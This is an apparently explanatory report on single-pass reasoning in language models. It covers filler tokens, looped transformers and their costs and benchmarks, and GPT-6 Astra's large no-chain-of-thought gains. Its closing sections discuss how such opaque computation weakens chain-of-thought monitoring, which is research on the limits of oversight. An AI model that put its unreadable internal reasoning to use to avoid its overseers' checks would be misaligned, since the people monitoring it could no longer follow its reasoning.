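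Some of the benefit of filler may have nothing to do with reasoning about the question. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler in Qwen3-235B from receiving any information from the earlier text, the gain on multiplication without solved examples remained. Filler can also lower accuracy. Lists of animals or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to almost zero, mostly because the model stopped giving short answers. A gain from filler is therefore only weak evidence of hidden computation unless researchers also examine the model's internals, as Brauer and colleagues did.

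### What the scores say about size

Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones seem to be better at single-pass reasoning. Anthropic sells its models in three tiers, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, presumably from largest to smallest. In the 4.5 generation, they scored 45.2%, 35.1% and 24.5% respectively on Greenblatt's maths problems. But Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes or how their training differed, so these scores can't establish that size caused the difference.

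Among the open models, whose sizes are known, larger models don't always score higher. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them on each token. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion and uses 22 billion, yet it scored slightly higher on the maths. Size also doesn't determine which models can use filler. Brauer and colleagues found that a Qwen 3 model with 480 billion parameters gained a little from filler on one task and nothing on addition, where DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both improved.

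*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a closed model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall, since a model has to store such facts and can't derive them by reasoning. Across 93 open models, recall rose steadily with the logarithm of total parameters. The 90% range is about a factor of three in each direction, so a closed model estimated at 3 trillion parameters could have 1 trillion or 9 trillion. Training that makes a model refuse more questions also lowers its estimated size.

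That is too imprecise to rank most rival models by size. Using it to explain the fact-chain scores would also be partly circular, because a model that remembers more facts will get a larger size estimate and probably a higher score too. Maths scores avoid this circularity, but Opus 4.5 did better on maths than the other Opus model, even though its price suggests it is the smaller of the two.

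## 2025 to 2026: running the same layers more than once

Besides training a model to use its layers better, a lab can run some of them more than once before the model produces a token, which adds depth without adding layers. A model built this way is called a looped transformer. Raschka traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Astra may use looping, according to press reports that OpenAI hasn't confirmed, but the evidence on how well it works comes from much smaller public models.

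### A loop inside the forward pass

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. It has only eight layers. One forward pass goes like this:

1. Two early layers turn the input tokens into vectors, *e*.
2. The model fills a second set of vectors, the state, with random numbers.
3. Four middle layers read *e* and the state and compute a new state. The model repeats this step, on average about 32 times in training.
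4. Two late layers turn the last state into scores for the next token, and the software picks one token.

In symbols, the third step is:

state after loop *i* = R(*e*, state after loop *i* − 1)

R stands for the four middle layers. With *r* loops, a token goes through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, which is 132 when *r* is 32. Each loop receives *e* again, so the question stays available as the state changes.

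Unlike a written token, a loop sends the whole vector back to earlier layers, and it leaves nothing a person could read.

Other designs repeat the entire stack. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, which was trained at ByteDance and several universities and runs all its layers four times. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small Chinese model that runs its 22-layer stack twice.

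### What a second run costs

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a running vector of 4,096 numbers. A typical layer then has about 12 × 4,096² = 201 million parameters, and each run of the layer takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. The lab could run the 32 layers twice or build 64 separate ones:

| | 32 layers, run once | 32 layers, run twice | 64 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
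| Parameters in the layers | 6.4 billion | 6.4 billion | 12.9 billion |
| Operations per token | 13 billion | 26 billion | 26 billion |
| Layers' worth of stored keys and values | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Serial depth | 2,560 | 5,120 | 5,120 |

The serial depths are calculated with the Redwood formula for a text of 32,768 tokens. The KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that attention can use them when processing later ones. The second run needs its own keys and values because the vectors entering each layer have changed.

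Running 32 layers twice gives the depth of 64 layers and uses as much compute, but with half the parameters. The saving is smaller if some layers run only once. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) tests a design with an effective depth of 32 layers, in which the first two and last two layers run once and the 14 in between run twice. It needs 56% of the parameters of 32 separate layers.

For long texts, the KV cache can matter more than the weights. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second run effectively doubled peak attention memory, which made the model impractical for long tasks on a computer with 32 GB until he changed how it read its prompt. Zhu and colleagues avoided most of this extra memory in Ouro by keeping only the cache from the fourth run while the model wrote its answer. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, went from 78.9% to 78.8%.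 The Nanbeige team also tried sharing one cache between runs, but the model did worse, so the team kept both caches.

### Going back for a fact

Looping might fix cases where a model finds the bridge entity too late. Suppose a 32-layer model stores the capital of Texas in layer 10 but works out "Texas" only in a later layer. On a second pass, layer 10 runs again as the 42nd step, with "Texas" now in its input, and can supply "Austin". Biran and colleagues' back-patching did much the same by hand, in models that had never been trained with a loop.

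Zhu and colleagues conjecture that looping helps partly because each new run through the layers gives the model another chance to retrieve a fact it didn't use before. The grokking experiments give this some support, because a small model that shared weights between its lower and upper layers could slowly learn to combine facts it had only seen separately.

However, this account can't explain every looped model's results. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model that runs each layer twice before moving to the next, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. By the time a late layer has found "Texas", both runs of the early layers are over. Yet after about 1.2 trillion training tokens, a smaller version of Loopie scored higher with this order than with repeating the whole stack. The score was an average over eight benchmarks, mostly of exam questions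 and common sense, so the result doesn't rule out that returning to early layers helps with chained facts.

*SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and others, found that the repeated layers in its models mostly attended to the same tokens on the second run as on the first, and made larger changes in much the same direction. The second run seems to strengthen the work of the first more than it starts a new step. However, this is an average over ordinary text, where few words need two hops.

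### Gains in reasoning, but not in recall

Looping adds no parameters, so it shouldn't let a model remember more. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training small models on up to 500,000 invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times.

The effect on reasoning was different. In another test, the models had to work out arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing any steps. For example, "+ * a b c" means (a × b) + c. On expressions with 24 operations, three layers scored 11% when run once and 92% when run four times. Twelve separate layers scored 35%, and so did six layers run twice, so the gain over separate layers depended heavily on how the team divided the 12 layer passes.

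They also used three-hop questions about the invented world of instructors and advisors from Yao and colleagues' experiments. A six-layer model needed fewer example questions if it ran its layers two or four times. This result is directly relevant to single-pass reasoning because the model had to recall each fact from its weights and answer immediately.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, a paper from Google, made the same comparison with language models trained on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The largest had 24 separate layers and a billion parameters:

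| | 24 layers, once | 12 layers, once | 12 layers, twice | 4 layers, six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.40 | 8.16 | 7.90 | 8.79 |
| Questions answered from memory | 11.2% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 33.9% | 26.9% | 30.8% | 26.2% |
| Maths word problems | 29.3% | 26.7% | 34.3% | 24.8% |
| Following variable assignments | 47.5% | 35.7% | 51.2% | 56.9% |

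Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. The last row shows results on puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", which need no remembered facts. A model that ran four layers six times did better on these puzzles than a model with 24 separate layers, even though its layers had only a sixth as many parameters. But it got little more than half as many questions right when it had to answer from memory.

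To measure how much of the benefit of separate layers a loop recovers, Saunshi and colleagues use this ratio:

share recovered = (looped − shallow) / (deep − shallow)

For 12 layers run twice, the share for questions answered from memory is (9.3 − 8.2) / (11.2 − 8.2), or 37%. For variable assignments it is 131%, meaning the looped model did better than the deep one.

The maths scores are less stable. When the team repeated only the middle four of 12 layers, again for 24 layer runs in total, the model recovered nearly all the lost recall, scoring 11.0%. But its maths score was 28.3%, slightly below that of 24 separate layers. It kept its advantage on variable assignments, scoring 56.5%.

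Larger models show a similar split, though the comparisons are looser. With 1.4 billion parameters and four runs, Ouro matched Qwen3-4B, a standard model, on a set of reasoning puzzles (both scored 71%) but trailed it on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, by 67% to 73%. The two models had different training data, and with four runs Ouro uses about as much computation per token as a standard model several times its size.

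Geiping and colleagues argue that Huginn, too, is short of facts but good at using them. Its accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 38.2% to 49.2% when the prompt included a relevant fact. That isn't convincing by itself, because Pythia-12B, an older model without a loop, gained more, from 35.4% to 48.0%.

### Turning up the loops at run time

A lab can run a loop in a finished model more times without more training, whereas adding separate layers would require it. If extra loops reliably improved answers, the lab could adjust the amount of single-pass reasoning by changing the loop count.

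Huginn's accuracy improves with more loops, but only up to a point. On easy science questions, it scored 57% with four loops, 66% with eight, 68% with 16 and 70% with 32. More loops seem to help most when the prompt gives the model more material to work through. On a harder set of science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops if the prompt had no solved examples, and after about 32 if it had 25 to 50 of them.

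Ouro trained with at most four runs in most of its training, and more than that made it worse. These are the scores of the 2.6-billion-parameter versions:

| Runs | MMLU (base model) | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 68.6% | 40.7% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 75.6% | 50.7% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 76.4% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 74.4% | 71.9% | 49.3% |
| 6 | 73.8% | 69.2% | 46.0% |
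| 8 | 72.2% | 39.3% | 24.3% |

The two maths columns come from a version that writes out its reasoning, so small errors can build up over thousands of tokens. That may be why it loses so much more at eight runs than the base model does on MMLU. Part of the big gain from one run to two comes from how the model was trained. It learned to answer after several runs, so it is bound to do badly when stopped after the first.

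The difference between Huginn and Ouro probably comes from training. Geiping and colleagues drew a random number of loops for each batch, occasionally far more than 32, so Huginn was trained at many depths. Even with suitable training, each extra loop helps less than the one before. *Parcae* (2026), a study of stable looped models, finds that the gains from extra loops at run time follow a saturating exponential curve, which means each loop closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to a ceiling. If one loop closes half the gap, four close 94% of it, and the next four close only another 6%.

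*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that looping raised the average score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 36.6 with one loop to 46.9 with five. With four or five loops and the same training compute, the model matched a standard model about twice its size on two reasoning benchmarks but trailed it overall.

### Why the largest models loop only twice

The largest public looped models use the fewest loops:

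| Model | Parameters | Separate layers | Loops | Layer runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 8 | 32 on average, for 4 of the layers | 132 |
| Ouro (2025) | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2 (2026) | 3 billion, without embeddings | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie (2026) | 20 billion | 27 | 2 | 54 |

Loopie runs fewer layers per token than GPT-3, which has 96 without any loop. A looped model is therefore not necessarily a deep one.

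One obstacle is unstable training. The same weights act on their own output again and again, so a small distortion can grow. If each loop stretches some part of the vector by 10%, 32 loops make it 21 times as large. Geiping and colleagues had two failed training runs before the one that produced Huginn. In the first, the vectors for all the tokens became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned not to use the state, and predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. They fixed these problems by changing how the layers rescale their numbers and by cutting the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops, saw sudden jumps in the error, and reduced the number to four.

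Later work has made longer loops easier to train. *Parcae* treats the loop as a dynamical system and limits how much the step that feeds in the input can stretch the vector. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) runs a ten-layer stack up to six times. It reports that some runs without its full set of stabilising methods never recovered from a jump in the error. Instability is therefore partly an engineering problem, and the practical number of loops may rise.

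The extra computation and memory are harder to avoid. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra loop is another full pass through the repeated layers, which can't start until the previous pass finishes, and that the standard KV cache grows with every loop. The user waits longer for each token, and training becomes more expensive.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what a lab gets in return. They trained 116 models that all ran 20 layers per token, but with a middle block that they ran once, twice, four times or eight times. The more often the block ran, the fewer separate layers it had. They then fitted a formula for how many ordinary parameters a looped model is worth:

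effective parameters = parameters used once + *r*^0.46 × parameters in the loop

Here *r* is the number of loops. If the exponent were 1, running a block twice would be as good as having two separate blocks, and if it were 0, the second run would be useless. At 0.46, two runs count as 1.4 separate blocks, four as 1.9 and eight as 2.6, while the compute rises in proportion to *r*. In the earlier example, 32 layers run twice would predict text about as well as 44 separate layers but use as much compute as 64.

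In their example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs like a standard model with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. Schwethelm and colleagues raised the exponent to 0.65 by giving the model several parallel running vectors, so it depends on the model's design. The exponent also describes how well models predict text, which depends a lot on remembered facts, so it may understate how much loops help reasoning.

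Several teams have found that running the layers twice works best. The Nanbeige team got only marginal gains from more runs, and training became slower and less stable. Gao and colleagues compared running each layer *N* times with having *N* times as many layers, and found that looping was most useful at two loops. *SMELT* also did better with two loops than with three or four. But all three results concern how best to use a fixed training budget. Gao and colleagues say that more loops could make sense where compute at run time is cheap, or for studying reasoning itself. A lab willing to pay for as much single-pass reasoning as possible might choose more loops.

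### Extra reasoning or cheaper memory

A looped model can't do anything that a model with separate layers and the same depth couldn't, because copying the looped weights into each separate layer would give the same outputs. Any advantage looping has for reasoning at a given depth must therefore come from training, where shared weights make some solutions easier to find. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be because a chain of lookups repeats the same operation. A loop can learn the operation once, while separate layers have to learn it at every depth.

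One reader, replying to the September 2026 post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, argues that nobody has shown a looped model to be much better than its equivalent with separate layers, except in its use of memory. The reader's example is Loopie, which fits this description. Gao and colleagues started from a standard design with 48 layers and 30 billion parameters. They replaced the 48 layers with 24 run twice, which freed enough memory to process twice as much text at a time on each chip. This made the hardware run more efficiently, and they used the gain to train a wider model with 27 layers. Loopie overtook the standard model after about 600 billion tokens. The two took equally long to train, but Gao and colleagues estimate that Loopie did about 42% more computation per token.

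This makes Loopie a good use of a lab's resources, but not a clean test of whether loops help reasoning. Its depth also increased only slightly, from 48 layer runs to 54.

Comparisons that favour looping more strongly often give the looped model much more compute, which is a bigger flaw. Geiping and colleagues trained a second version of Huginn that ran its middle block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, Huginn scored 10% on GSM8K with written steps and the second version scored 2%. But Huginn was running 132 layers and the second version only eight, so the result shows that depth helps without showing that looping is a good way to get it. Gao and colleagues say that Huginn should be compared with a standard model with 112 billion parameters, which is Huginn's 3.5 billion parameters multiplied by its 32 passes through the loop. That would give the standard model too much compute,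 since only 1.5 billion of Huginn's parameters are in the loop. By Geiping and colleagues' own figure, Huginn takes about as much compute to run as a standard model with 50 billion parameters.

Nanbeige4.2 has a similar problem. It scored 92.7% on GSM8K, compared with 85.9% for its predecessor, but its developers changed the training data as well as adding the loop. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic exam, rose by 16 points. Looping does little to increase stored knowledge, so better data probably account for a good part of the improvement.

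*SMELT* is the most careful comparison so far. It keeps compute per token, total parameters and KV cache size nearly equal between looped and standard models. This is possible in a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In one pair of models, the standard version has 12 layers, and the looped version runs the middle six twice, for 18 layer runs. To offset the extra runs, *SMELT* narrows the looped model's running vector from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. It then raises the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the lost parameters.

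The looped models predicted text better at every size, up to 54 billion parameters. By the team's fitted curves, they needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to match the standard ones. The gain was largest on code and grew with the number of solved examples in the prompt. So looping can do more than save memory. But some of the benefit may come from depth alone, because the looped version was also deeper and narrower, and *SMELT* doesn't report how a standard model with 18 separate narrow layers would have done.

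Saunshi and colleagues have better evidence that shared weights help by themselves. They trained a model with 24 separate layers and added a penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. This saves no memory or compute when the model runs, because all 24 layers are still there. Perplexity barely changed, from 7.40 to 7.38, but the maths score rose from 29.3% to 36.4% and the score on variable assignments from 47.5% to 57.2%. The paper claims that such a bias matters, a claim that the reader who replied to the post could not find anyone making. The evidence comes from one model size, and with a weaker penalty the score on variable assignments fell to 42.5%, so the effect may be less dependable than the best figures suggest.

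The evidence that looping improves single-pass reasoning comes mostly from tests of small models on puzzles and invented facts. The larger comparisons used general benchmarks, and some let the model write out its steps. Ouro's three-hop questions most resemble Greenblatt's chains of facts, but they were about an invented world and were tested on six-layer models.

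## September 2026: GPT-6 Astra's jump without written reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can do far more than earlier ones when it can't write out its reasoning. OpenAI saw the improvement even on questions that call for an immediate number, where a model can't work through the problem in its answer or in a tool call.

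OpenAI switched off Astra's reasoning for its own tests, but it does not plan to offer that setting to customers. Outsiders instead chose low reasoning effort, told the model to answer immediately, and checked that it used no reasoning tokens. They also found a large jump, though its size depends heavily on the task.

### The same tests for GPT-5.5 and Astra

The broadest comparison is *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026 that sets Astra beside GPT-5.5 on 37 tests. In 31 of them the answer is a single token, and the other six ask for longer answers. These are some of the single-token scores:

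| Test | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains of up to ten hops | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne questions | 59% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 64% | 89% |
| Test-case prediction (software) | 54% | 98% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
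| KenKen (a relative of sudoku) | 3% | 15% |

Sally-Anne questions come from child psychology and ask where someone will look for an object that another person moved while they were away. ARC-AGI puzzles show pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The usual answer is a whole grid, which doesn't fit into one token, so these scores probably aren't comparable with published ARC-AGI results.

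Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 tests and gained 19.5 percentage points on average. The gain was about 50 points in abstract reasoning (the first five rows of the table). It was 23 points in puzzles and 14 in maths and science, where GPT-5.5 already scored 97% or more on two of the seven tests, which left little room for improvement on those two.

The post concludes that Astra is much better at tasks that need serial reasoning, and includes all the puzzles among them. That seems to overstate the gain on sudoku, where the score rose by only six points. Sudoku and KenKen often require trying a number, following the consequences and backtracking, which may take more serial steps than Astra can fit into one pass.

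The perfect score on lookups includes chains of ten hops. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered just over three quarters of Greenblatt's four-hop questions with all the facts in the prompt. However, ten hops don't necessarily require ten sequential steps. If the prompt supplies the links, a model can repeatedly combine them in pairs, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's swap problem, and finish in four rounds.

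The team tested the two models differently. Astra had a new system prompt, supplied by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, that told it not to plan or check and to put the answer in its first token. The team asked Astra each question once, but sampled eight answers from GPT-5.5 with some randomness. The team doubts that these differences matter much. A better prompt might add a few points, but it's hard to believe that it raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 1% to 55%. Rerunning GPT-5.5 with the new prompt would show how much the prompt contributed.

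The maths test has 897 problems and appears to be nearly the same set that Greenblatt used in December 2025. The best model in his comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 47.1% of his problems after one reading, with ten solved examples in the prompt. Astra's 77% is therefore a large improvement over every model he compared, not only over OpenAI's earlier models.

### Half an hour of competition maths

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured Astra's no-CoT time horizon on competition maths. This is how long humans take on problems that the model solves half the time without written reasoning. OpenAI reported in the system card that the horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

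Greenblatt's earlier *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* used the same kind of measure and put Opus 4.5's horizon at about 3.5 minutes. So Sol roughly matched Anthropic's best model from at least half a year earlier, and Astra's horizon was almost nine times as long. The comparison between Sol and Astra is more reliable because the institute tested both.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a horizon of 15 minutes from the curve for the 897 maths problems alone. The team also refitted the curve to random redraws of the data, varying the human times as well. The middle estimate was then 24 minutes, and 95% of the estimates fell between 17 and 41 minutes, a range that excludes the original 15. The team explains that the two kinds of estimate can differ a lot when the curve is shallow, and recommends relying on the range.

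Two teams got broadly similar figures on maths. They may have used some of the same problems, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. The institute also had little time for its tests and warns that contamination may have inflated its result.

### Ten tests that nobody has written

A single horizon for all kinds of task is much harder to find. The method needs tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails, and failure has to become more common as tasks get longer. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 tests, and the suite has few long tasks that Astra might have failed.

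On the 31 single-token tests, Astra's fitted curve of success against task length is very flat, with a steepness, β, of 0.276. A task ten times as long divides the odds of success by only about 1.9 (10^0.276).

On this curve, Astra solves 80% of one-minute tasks, or odds of 4 to 1. The odds fall to even when tasks are 4^(1/0.276) times as long, or about 150 times, which puts the horizon at 2.5 hours. Because the curve is so flat, a small change in the data can move the horizon a lot. Across 10,000 random redraws, the middle estimate was 7.2 hours, and the 95% range ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the suite.

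The team therefore added ten imaginary tests of 500 questions each, to balance the ten real tests that Astra had nearly mastered. The questions would take a person from 2 hours in the easiest test to 96 hours in the hardest, and the team assumed that Astra would get every one wrong. With these tests included, β doubles to 0.554 and the horizon falls to 18.7 minutes, with a 95% range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. The length at which Astra solves 80% of tasks hardly changes, rising from 60 seconds to 90, so the real data determine that length much better than they determine the horizon.

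The result depends on how many imaginary tests the team adds, and less on how long they are. These are the middle estimates of the horizon:

| Shortest imaginary test | 1 test | 3 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 37 minutes | 18 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 4 hours | 1.2 hours | 43 minutes | 24 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 60 minutes | 36 minutes | 28 minutes |

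One reader of the post asked what justifies the zeros. Anyone who believes in the curve should use its predictions, which aren't zero. The curve for the real tests gives Astra a 52% chance of success on a two-hour task and 27% even on a 96-hour one.

The second of those numbers rather supports the team, because nobody expects a model to do four days of human work in a single pass. The team replied that the curve is also uninformative when a model has mastered so many of the tests. Astra does badly on some tasks that take people much less time, such as KenKen and sudoku, so there must be long tasks it would fail completely. With just three such tests in the suite, at 32, 64 and 128 hours, the middle estimate would have been 60 minutes, with a range from 11 minutes to 5.9 hours. The team accepts that the method isn't very principled.

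The writer of a further comment agreed that Astra would score zero on some long tests, but not on every possible test above two hours. They would not have been surprised by a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, and pointed to a post by Nanda where Astra's skills without written reasoning looked unusually uneven. They preferred to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes.

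That conclusion fits the data better than a range with two firm ends. The lower end stays between 6 and 13 minutes whether the team adds no imaginary tests or twenty, but the upper end of one hour comes almost entirely from the zeros. Leaving out the tests on which Astra's results hardly varied gave 9.2 minutes, which the team considers too low because Astra had mastered most of those tests. The team's best guess for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes. GPT-5.5's estimate is 3.0 minutes, but its 95% range runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

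Astra's results also vary too much between tasks for a single figure to describe them well. Its middle estimate is 15 seconds for KenKen, 90 seconds for sudoku, 5.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2 and 24 minutes for competition maths. The post gives a median of only two to three minutes across the 16 tests with a usable horizon, and suggests comparing this with GPT-5.5's 3.0. Those 16 tests exclude causal reasoning, Sally-Anne questions, lookup chains and ARC-AGI-1, where Astra improved by 37 to 64 points, so the similar medians don't mean that Astra made no progress.

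### From Belgrade back to Einstein

Subramani's questions show more directly where Astra runs out of steps. Several of them form a series in which each question hides the starting point of the one before. The shortest starts from Belgrade, and Astra has to make three hops:

1. Find the inventor after whom the city named its international airport.
2. Count the letters in the inventor's surname.
3. Name the element that has this atomic number.

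The next question replaces Belgrade with the national capital farthest down the Danube, which adds a hop. The third replaces the Danube with the longest river that flows through Ulm, and the fourth replaces Ulm with the city where Albert Einstein was born. All four questions have the same final answer.

| Starting point | Hops | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
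| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

With 50 runs each, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. The fall from 62% to 20% is too large for that, and it is the most interesting result in the series because Einstein's birthplace is such an easy fact. The longer chain probably no longer fits reliably into one pass, since occasional recall failures alone should have made this extra hop only slightly harder. The more convoluted wording may also have contributed.

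Even the 20% may overstate Astra's ability. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that loses track halfway can still name the right element by luck. Also, 50 runs of one question measure how consistently Astra answers that question, but not how well it would do on 50 different questions of the same length.

Extra hops don't always lower accuracy. Another of Subramani's questions asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra got this right in all 20 runs, and Sol in none. A longer version identifies the grain by a country's national drink, and the country by its flag. Astra again got it right every time, while Sol was right in one of 20 runs. A model might skip some of these hops, since only a few grains share their first three letters with a common first name, but the Danube question has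 no such shortcut.

Both models failed every time they tried to decode a six-word message using one solved example. To do this, a model has to discover the rule before it can apply it, which people would normally do with pencil and paper.

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of them requires a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two or three. In January, every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four hops, even with filler. Subramani calls his study unsystematic, and he selected the published examples because they were instructive. But Astra did no worse than Sol on any of his 24 prompts, over 540 runs per model. He also made up many of the questions himself, so they are unlikely to have been in Astra's training data.

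He points out that people who know the facts could answer most of the questions Astra gets wrong in less than two minutes each, which is hard to reconcile with a general horizon of half an hour. A maths problem that takes a person 30 minutes may involve a lot of work that a network can do in parallel, while six chained facts take a person very little time but have to be recalled one after another.

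### What a count to 500 adds

Filler tokens helped Astra considerably with maths. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the team added counts of various lengths after the question. The changes below are in percentage points, with a correction for lucky guesses:

| Filler | Competition maths | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Count to 10 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Count to 50 | +6.5 | +1.1 |
| Count to 100 | +9.5 | +3.7 |
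| Count to 500 | +12.4 | +3.7 |
| Count to 1,000 | +11.6 | +2.7 |

Reading a count to 500 raised Astra's maths score from 77.1% without filler to about 89.5%, which removed more than half of its errors. In Greenblatt's test, Opus 4.5 had gained 5.8 points from a count to 300. Opus 4.5 needed up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning to reach 90.6%, about one point above Astra's score with filler, on what appears to be nearly the same set of problems.

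Filler tokens add no layers, so they probably helped with parallel work or made each step more reliable, as in earlier models. The maths horizon is also less definite, because adding 500 filler tokens to the prompt would lengthen it without changing the model.

Filler didn't help on every task. Astra already scored at or near 100% on lookup chains and causal reasoning, so filler couldn't raise those scores noticeably. On a set of strategy questions with numerical answers, a count to 10 lowered its score by 14 points, and a count to 100 lowered it by 10 points. Nobody has explained why, though in earlier tests on other models, some kinds of filler hurt performance by disrupting the format of the answer.

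### A playing card as 45,000 numbers

A test from November hints at a different kind of hidden computation. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) turned a picture of the jack of spades into a plain list of colour values. The picture was 100 by 150 pixels, with three values per pixel, so the list had 45,000 numbers. It didn't include the picture's width, so nothing marked where one row ended and the next began.

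They asked Astra to read the file and say what it was, using no tool except the one that opened it. Astra recognised image data and, when they asked what the image might be, guessed the jack of spades. It said it was more confident that the image showed a playing card than it was of the rank and suit. It named the card again when they made the picture 94 pixels wide, so it had not simply tried a width of 100 because that is a round number.

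To recognise the card's layout, Astra had to compare values hundreds of places apart in the list and find the right distance between them. Eam and Skye take this as a sign that such models can do a lot of opaque computation in their forward passes. They may be right, but their prompt prohibited tools without prohibiting written reasoning, and Astra's reply was several sentences long. The result is therefore weaker evidence of single-pass reasoning than a test in which the first token has to be the answer.

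## Since September 2026: competing explanations of the jump

Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in several ways, so it is hard to say which change improved its single-pass reasoning. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as people intend). The blogger alexcloudstar reports in *GPT-6 Astra Review* that Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, said this was by far the company's largest training run and the first to use more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining. According to the system card, OpenAI also changed the mix of pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning, both to improve alignment. If a press report is right, Astra also has a new architecture.

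### What is known of Astra's design

Just before the release, the news site The Information, citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development, reported that Astra is a looped transformer, a design also called recurrent depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post from the following day, says the article also reported that OpenAI's method resembles that of Geiping and colleagues, who built Huginn, and that OpenAI is limiting the method's use to keep the chain of thought readable.

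Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded the day before the release, writing that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" (TNW, 2026). This neither confirms looping nor rules it out. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, points out that an ordinary model with twice as many layers as GPT-4 would also fit the statement, though he still thinks it highly likely that Astra loops.

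Under Pachocki's limit, if GPT-4 has a depth of 100, Astra's depth, including loops, could be anything from 50 to 200. A stack of layers with a depth of 50 reaches 200 if it runs four times, but only 100, the same as GPT-4, if it runs twice. The post's guess of three or four loops assumes that Astra's stack is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. If Pachocki's statement also covers Sol, Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol, or no deeper.

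Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the day a frontier lab trains a recurrent language model at full scale would be among the darkest of the current AI era, and that this day had not come. He may have meant only networks that carry their internal state from one token to the next, which is what "recurrent" usually describes, and not looped transformers, which repeat layers within a single token. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Korbak and several colleagues at length, and takes OpenAI's position to be that Astra does loop, but only a little.

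### Better or larger pretraining

Three days after the release, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) gave three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' chains of thought. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, and they are getting better at managing their own reasoning. The third reason is that with "improved pretraining performance", models "become much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". This is the closest thing to an official explanation of the jump.

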